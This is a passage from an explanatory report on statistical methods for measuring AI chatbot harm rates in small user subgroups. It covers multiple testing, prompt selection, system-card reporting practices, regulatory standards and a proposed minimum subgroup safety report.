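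Simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 observations each used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a target false discovery rate of 5%. When half of the groups moderately exceeded the tolerance, the strict test found 19% of them and the more sensitive screening test found 58%. On average, 4% of the strict test's flags were false, compared with 16% of the screening test's. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the screening test falsely flagged at least one group in 90% of audits, compared with 5% for the strict test.

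Some of the screening test's alarms are unrelated to disparity. Part of the test pairs observations from the same group and checks whether the differences within pairs average zero. Their expected average is zero whatever the group's disparity, so this part raises an alarm 5% of the time by chance. According to the paper's formula for large samples, the more sensitive version of the test is equivalent to adding these random alarms to an ordinary one-sided test at the 8% level. Together, the two parts give false alarms 12.6% of the time for a group exactly at the tolerance. An ordinary test at the 12.6% level would detect more violations and raise fewer alarms about groups well within the tolerance. Separating screening from formal findings is useful, but a developer can do so by using a looser ordinary test for screening.

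Tang and colleagues also analysed COMPAS. Among defendants rated high-risk, they found with 90% confidence that African-American defendants reoffended at a rate at least 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants. That is enough to establish a violation of a one-point tolerance but not of a three-point tolerance. They describe their result as stronger than the 1.87 points that Cherian and Candès reported, but the two analyses used different numbers of defendants (2,174 and 2,525), so the difference may not come from the method. Their intervals for smaller groups are not simultaneous, so the most extreme ones, such as the interval for white women under 25, deserve extra caution.

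### Choosing the fix that helps the worst group

Selection creates another problem when a developer tries several fixes and keeps the one with the best result for the worst group. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) studied this problem with prompts, the written instructions that tell a model how to do a task. They compared alternative prompts, most of them written by automated methods, and measured how much the best one improved accuracy in the worst-performing group. To estimate how large a gain chance alone would produce, they resampled the test examples thousands of times. Each time, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain, so that none had a real advantage, and recorded the largest remaining gain.

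| Task | Groups | Prompts | Best gain, in points | Average best gain by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments mentioning different identities | 8 | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Contradictions in different genres of text | 10 | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Toxic comments in different languages | 6 | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

Only the gain for contradictions was clearly larger than chance would produce. On the first task, the best of the 36 prompts did worse than the best of 36 would do on average if none had a real advantage.

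The worst-group figure can also hide a real improvement. In the language task, one prompt raised accuracy in Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points. But accuracy in German fell slightly, making it the worst language, so the reported worst-group gain was only 2.4 points and not statistically significant. The researchers recommend also reporting the gain for the group that was worst at the start.

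Dividing the same data into more groups makes real gains harder to detect. Of 22 prompts for the contradiction task, 17 had significant gains on the whole test set, but none did in the worst of ten random groups made from the same examples. The prompts and the model's answers were unchanged, but each group contained only a tenth of the examples.

Four prompts significantly improved accuracy for the group that originally did worst. None of these gains carried over to two other models, and in three of the eight comparisons the prompt made accuracy significantly worse. A developer who uses a new prompt to fix a problem for a subgroup should therefore retest that prompt after changing the model. The study measured accuracy on balanced test sets with at least 400 examples in almost every group. Results for rare harms in small groups would be noisier.

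### Confirming a group found in the data

A developer who searches freely can always find a group that the system appears to fail. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. Realistic searches have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a program sorts 50,000 conversations into 1,000 clusters of 50, and every cluster has a true harm rate of 1%. There is about an 80% chance that at least one cluster will contain four or more harmful conversations, a rate of at least 8%. Someone who reads that cluster will probably be able to think of a plausible reason for the high rate.

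Because the developer chose the cluster for its high rate, confirming the finding requires new conversations, and the developer must write down how to identify the group before looking at them. Testing one group this way requires no correction for the earlier search. The test needs at least three harmful conversations out of 82 to show that the group's rate exceeds 1%, and it has a 78% chance of doing so if the true rate is 5%. If the search produced ten candidate groups, the developer has to correct for ten tests, not for all 1,000 clusters.

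Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the original data, using one half to find groups and the other to test them. This is convenient for large groups, but half of a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only about five from the subgroup in the running example. For a group that small, the developer will usually have to collect new conversations that match the group's description. These should come from different users, since more conversations with the same people could repeat whatever made the group look bad. An e-process like the one in the adaptive audits above avoids a fixed split, because the auditor chooses each bet before seeing the next label.

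Developers also need fresh data to judge a fix. In the example with 100 groups that all have a harm rate of 2%, the worst group has a measured rate of 6.2% on average. If the developer applies a fix that does nothing and then labels 100 new conversations from that group, the expected rate is 2%, and the fix will seem to have removed two thirds of the harm. To avoid this, the developer should also take a new sample of the group's conversations with the old version and compare the two new samples.

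## What laboratories should report about subgroup safety

To calculate an upper bound on a harm rate, a reader needs to know how many trials the developer ran and how many were harmful. Developers rarely publish both numbers. In a preliminary review of nine of AI developers' public documents, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. That result is probably the one in the Claude 2 model card, which reported four flagged prompts out of 328. None of the documents reported how strongly the responses were correlated.

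### What recent system cards contain

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), two configurations of the same model, gives ranges for most of its safety results. It covers harmful requests in seven languages but pools the languages in its main tables. When the model ran without a system prompt (standing instructions from the company that deploys it), 0.7% of its responses to requests related to suicide and self-harm were harmful. If the prompts were divided evenly between the languages, the true rate could be 0.7% in each of them, or 4.9% in one and zero in the other six. All seven languages are widely spoken, so the results don't measure safety in less widely spoken ones such as Burmese.

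Anthropic also tested longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, with another Claude model playing the user. The new model responded appropriately throughout 60% (±14 points) of them without a system prompt, and 94% (±7 points) with the one used on Claude.ai. The tables don't give the number of conversations or explain the ranges. In an earlier post on users' well-being, Anthropic described the error bars on similar results as 95% confidence intervals. If these ranges are also 95% intervals, each implies about 50 conversations.

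The range around 94% extends to 101%, which suggests that Anthropic used the normal approximation. The previous model, Claude Fable 5, scored 100% in the same test on Claude.ai, and the table gives no range for that score. If that test also had 50 independent conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 5.8%.

The card describes the new model's overall performance in this area as comparable to that of Mythos 5, which scored 54% without a system prompt. With 50 conversations per model, the 95% interval for the six-point improvement would run from about 13 points worse to 25 points better. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 similarly describes the mental health results as comparable to the previous model's, and a small drop in election integrity as within the margin of error. Neither description includes how large a decline the tests could have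 missed.

The Fable 5.1 card does give the number of conversations for a new test of influence operations. Anthropic generated ten from each of 16 scenarios, or 160 in total. Conversations from the same scenario are probably correlated, and if the intraclass correlation were 0.1, the effective sample size would be only 84.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate tests for users under 18. The new model did better than its predecessor in all six categories, which include self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases and warns that the scores don't show how often failures occur in ordinary use. It also ran the tests with its protections for teenagers on, so the scores don't cover teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults.

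The card gives 95% confidence intervals for some of its jailbreak tests, so OpenAI already has a format for reporting the intervals that its 2025 figures on sensitive conversations lack.

### What existing rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct legal requirement. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must give the companies that deploy them instructions for use that describe, where appropriate, the system's performance for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used. The technical documentation must also state the system's accuracy for those groups. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by other EU safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties usually won't apply to a general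 chatbot, because it is not automatically a high-risk system.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. The city's rules let the auditor leave out of the comparison any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must justify the exclusion and give the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate.

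The subgroup in the running example, with 0.1% of conversations, is far below that cutoff. A group's share of cases is also a poor guide to how much a study can show about it. The auditor could leave out a group with 1.9% of 100,000 cases, even though its 1,900 members are enough to bound the harm rate at about 0.16% if none is harmed. The auditor would have to include a group with 2.1% of 1,000 cases, even though it has only 21 members and the bound would be 13.3%.

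The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends realistic test sets that represent expected use, and says accuracy results may include separate figures for different segments of the data. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is harder to estimate because the benchmark contains only some of them.

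Drug regulators set explicit sample sizes. ICH E1, an international guideline from 1994, covers drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. It expects about 1,500 people to have taken the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. According to the guideline, if none of those 100 has a serious adverse event, there is reasonable assurance that the one-year rate is no more than 3%, which is the bound given by the rule of three.

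| Standard | Binding? | Requirement for groups | Minimum sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems once the postponed duties apply | Accuracy for the groups on which the system is meant to be used | None |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, for employers and employment agencies that use these tools | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations | None, but auditors may leave categories under 2% out of the comparison |
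| NIST guidance | No | Separate results are optional | None |
| ICH E1 | No, but regulators use it when assessing drugs | None | About 1,500 in total, with 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year |

None of these standards requires a chatbot developer to publish an upper bound on the harm rate for a small group.

### What carries over from medicine

ICH E1 sets the number of patients and the length of treatment separately, because a large study lasting two weeks can't reveal harm that takes six months to develop. Similarly, a developer can't measure emotional dependence on a chatbot by labelling more single conversations, and has to follow some users over time.

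The guideline also states that the trials aren't expected to characterize events that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000, so companies and regulators have to keep monitoring for them after approval. A system card could similarly state the lowest harm rate that the developer's tests could rule out, and the developer could publish further results after launch.

The sample sizes don't carry over. The 1,500 people include everyone who took the drug, and a random sample of 1,500 conversations would contain only one or two from the subgroup in the running example. ICH E7 suggests at least 100 older patients for drugs that treat conditions common to both older and younger people. Even if 100 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 3%.

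Drug companies also have to recruit every patient and expose them to possible danger. A developer whose service handles 100 million conversations a day already gets 1,500 new ones every 1.3 seconds, and lacks only reliable labels. But chatbot models change quickly, unlike a drug, which remains the same chemical for decades. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and added information about two more models on September 22. A developer that follows users for a year may replace the model they started with before the year is over.

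### A minimum report

Independent safety tests often leave out the same information that developers do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 94% acknowledge uncertainty, typically through disclaimers, but only 34% specify which risks they don't cover. It also offers ten recommendations and a checklist for benchmark designers.

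Kaur's template is more statistical and has 22 fields to complete for each model and category of harm. Neither it nor Yu and colleagues' recommendations are designed specifically for subgroups, so a subgroup report needs some additional items.

**Groups and limits fixed in advance.** A developer who chooses these after seeing the results can leave out the failing groups or loosen the limit. Kaur also wants developers to register their sampling strategy and decision criteria before deciding whether to deploy a model. She derives the required strength of evidence from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let O be the prior odds that the system is unsafe. Release is the better choice only if the odds after the test are at most 1/L, so the likelihood ratio must be at most

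τ = 1 / (L × O).

A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and starts from even odds, needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 to approve the release. Reaching that ratio for a harm rate of 1% against one of 0.5% takes 915 conversations without harm. The formula doesn't determine how bad harm to people in crisis is compared with a delay, so the developer has to make that judgement and publish it.

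Laboratories should report the unit they counted and the exact counts. A success rate of 94% could mean 47 out of 50 or 940 out of 1,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 14.8% in the first case and 7.4% in the second. Readers can calculate the bound themselves if they have the counts. Yu and colleagues also ask for the exact version of the model, the system prompt, the judge and the scoring guide. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card shows why such records matter. On September 22, the company corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

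Laboratories should report how they sampled conversations, because a harm rate applies only to the kind of conversation that the sample represents. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On one measure of wording, the average similarity was 0.18 among the test prompts but 0.057 between test prompts and real messages. Results on such prompts therefore aren't harm rates in ordinary use.

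Yu and colleagues suggest making benchmark results more realistic by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, this gives 0.001% for self-harm. (The figures in their table for violence and sexual content, 1.15% and 0.12%, don't match the table's own inputs, which give 0.15% and 0.90%.) The product helps estimate total harm on the service. For a subgroup, it equals the group's contribution to the overall average, which is only 0.005% in the running example. A developer should therefore publish the group's share and its harm rate separately.

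**Label error rates.** Kaur's template covers how often a test succeeds on a *positive control*, a model already known to have the dangerous capability. A subgroup report needs a similar check on its labels. The developer can run the classifier on conversations known to come from the group, and the judge on responses known to be harmful, and publish how many each misses. To measure false alarms, the developer also needs to run the classifier on conversations from outside the group and the judge on harmless responses.

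Laboratories should report the effective sample size and the upper bound, which show how much the data can rule out. If the conversations are correlated, Kaur recommends reporting both the exact bound from the original counts and a second bound that allows for the correlation.

Laboratories should report the smallest difference their test could reliably detect. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "comparable to the previous model" means the models performed similarly or the test was too small to detect a difference. Kaur requires developers to choose this difference before the test.

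Laboratories should report how many groups they tested, including any whose results they don't discuss. Readers need this number to judge how likely it is that a group passed or failed by chance.

Laboratories should list the groups about which they can make no safety claim, because readers may assume that a group left out of a report passed. Yu and colleagues similarly recommend listing the risks that a benchmark doesn't cover, and Kaur asks for a declaration about harms too rare for any feasible test.

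### The report for the running example

Suppose the subgroup in the running example is conversations with users in crisis. The developer wants to certify each of 20 groups separately at a limit of 1%, with the Bonferroni correction, and plans to label 913 conversations from each. A group then passes only if at most one of those conversations is harmful. The report for this group might look like this.

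| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Group | Conversations in which the user is in a crisis, under a published definition; about 0.1% of all conversations |
| Limit, fixed in advance | Harm rate below 1%; the group passes with at most one harmful conversation in 913 |
| Chance of passing | 77% if the true rate is 0.1%; 6% if it is 0.5% |
| Unit | One conversation, with no more than one per user |
| Counts | 46 harmful out of 913 (5.0%) |
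| Sampling design | Random conversations screened until reviewers had confirmed 913 group members; 1,014,000 screened and 1,926 flagged |
| Errors in identifying the group | The classifier found 180 of 200 conversations known to come from the group |
| Errors in labelling harm | Two reviewers disagreed on 37 of the 913 conversations, and a third decided |
| Effective sample size | 913 |
| Upper bound | 6.4%, or 7.4% if the bounds for all 20 groups must hold together |
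| Smallest detectable difference | With 913 conversations from the next version, a fall to 2.5% or a rise to 8.3% |
| Groups tested | 20, of which 15 passed, four were undecided and this one exceeded the limit |
| No claim possible | Burmese speakers in a crisis (no harm in 20 conversations, upper bound 13.9%); users writing in languages that no reviewer could read |

The one-sided lower bound on this group's harm rate is 3.9%, which is strong evidence that the rate exceeds 1%, not just a failure to certify that it is lower. Reviewer error probably doesn't explain this result, because reviewers would have had to label about 4% of the harmless conversations as harmful.

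The counts cover only conversations that the classifier flagged. If it misses a tenth of the group's conversations, the harm rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 4.5%, with all the missed ones harmless, to 14.5%, with all of them harmful. Allowing for chance error in both the harm rate and the classifier's sensitivity widens this range to about 3% to 20%. The group is still over the 1% limit, but even if the laboratory had found no harm in the flagged conversations, it could not have certified that the whole group met that limit.

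The developer should also publish the counts for the four undecided groups, rather than describe them as failing or leave them out. A group with the running example's baseline harm rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of passing, so about four of 19 such groups would miss the certificate by chance.

Outsiders could check the arithmetic in a subgroup report but not the labels. Kaur recommends independent evaluators, whose distinctive role would be to judge whether a test's design can support the developer's claim. These evaluators could also check the labels by relabeling a random part of the sample.

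### Privacy

Totals from a large service reveal little about any one person, but very small counts could identify someone. For any sample of fewer than ten conversations, a developer could withhold the counts and state that no claim is possible. This would lose little information, since even nine conversations without a failure give an upper bound of 28% on the failure rate.

Collecting the data is a bigger intrusion. In the example, reviewers read 1,926 private conversations, more than half of them from people outside the group. The report should state how many conversations reviewers read so that readers can weigh the intrusion against what the developer learned.

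Volunteered conversations are less intrusive. In one test, Anthropic had newer models continue conversations about mental health struggles that users had shared through its feedback button. These conversations can show how a model handles a difficult situation, but people who press a feedback button are not a random sample of users. A developer that reads only volunteered conversations should list the subgroup as one for which it can make no claim about real use.

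### Cost

Kaur argues that her template requires only data that a laboratory already has when it evaluates a model. This is true of the counts and the exact bound, which take minutes to add to a system card, but less true of the whole template, which also requires results on new kinds of attack. The laboratory may not have labelled any conversations for small subgroups.

In the example, 913 conversations from each of 20 groups make 18,260. If two reviewers each spend five minutes on every conversation, the work takes about 3,000 hours, which is less than two years for one person. False alarms and repeating the tests for every new model would add to this. A company with 100 million conversations a day can probably afford it, but a small developer may not be able to.

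Yu and colleagues grade their checklist items by effort and warn that the checklist's demands could increase existing inequalities between researchers. A small developer can still use the same form with fewer groups and wider bounds. If testers find no problems in 20 conversations, reporting the upper bound of 13.9% takes almost no work and is more useful than saying only that they found none.

### Misuse of published weaknesses

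If a developer reports that its model refuses fewer harmful requests in Igbo, attackers learn which language to try. The developer could give regulators the full result immediately and publish it after a fixed period, even if it hasn't fixed the weakness. Without a deadline, developers could cite the risk of attacks to withhold results indefinitely. The test prompts can remain confidential. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access, mainly because models eventually do well on public ones.

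This objection is much weaker when the person harmed is the user. An attacker gains little from learning that a chatbot often gives bad advice to people in crisis, but those people, their families and their doctors could use the information.

Competitors and journalists could also misuse the figures. A developer that tests 100 groups will find more failures than one that tests five, and may appear less safe as a result. Comparing upper bounds on each group's failure rate, instead of failure counts, would reduce this problem. A group with no labelled conversations has an upper bound of 100%, so a developer could improve its published figures by testing more groups.

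### False precision

An upper bound of 6.4% accounts for chance, but not for a biased sample or a poor definition of harm. Yu and colleagues propose treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in real use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. But a developer could choose a margin that lets its system pass. The wider range of 3% to 20% in the example is easier to check, because each step follows from a published count and a stated assumption.

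Yu and colleagues' own test of chatbots on mental health scenarios involving American teenagers shows how much can depend on such assumptions. They estimate that GPT-5.6-sol's potential harm in conversations about suicide attempts is about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, even though both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Most of the difference comes from the assumed shares of users, 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. The researchers call the estimates illustrative. An automated judge scored the responses, and its scores exactly matched expert judgments on 77% of 30 sampled items.

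The table includes the inputs, so readers can see that the ratio mainly reflects popularity. They can also spot a possible error: Gemini has a 10% share but 14,000 monthly interactions, almost twice what that share implies given ChatGPT's figures.
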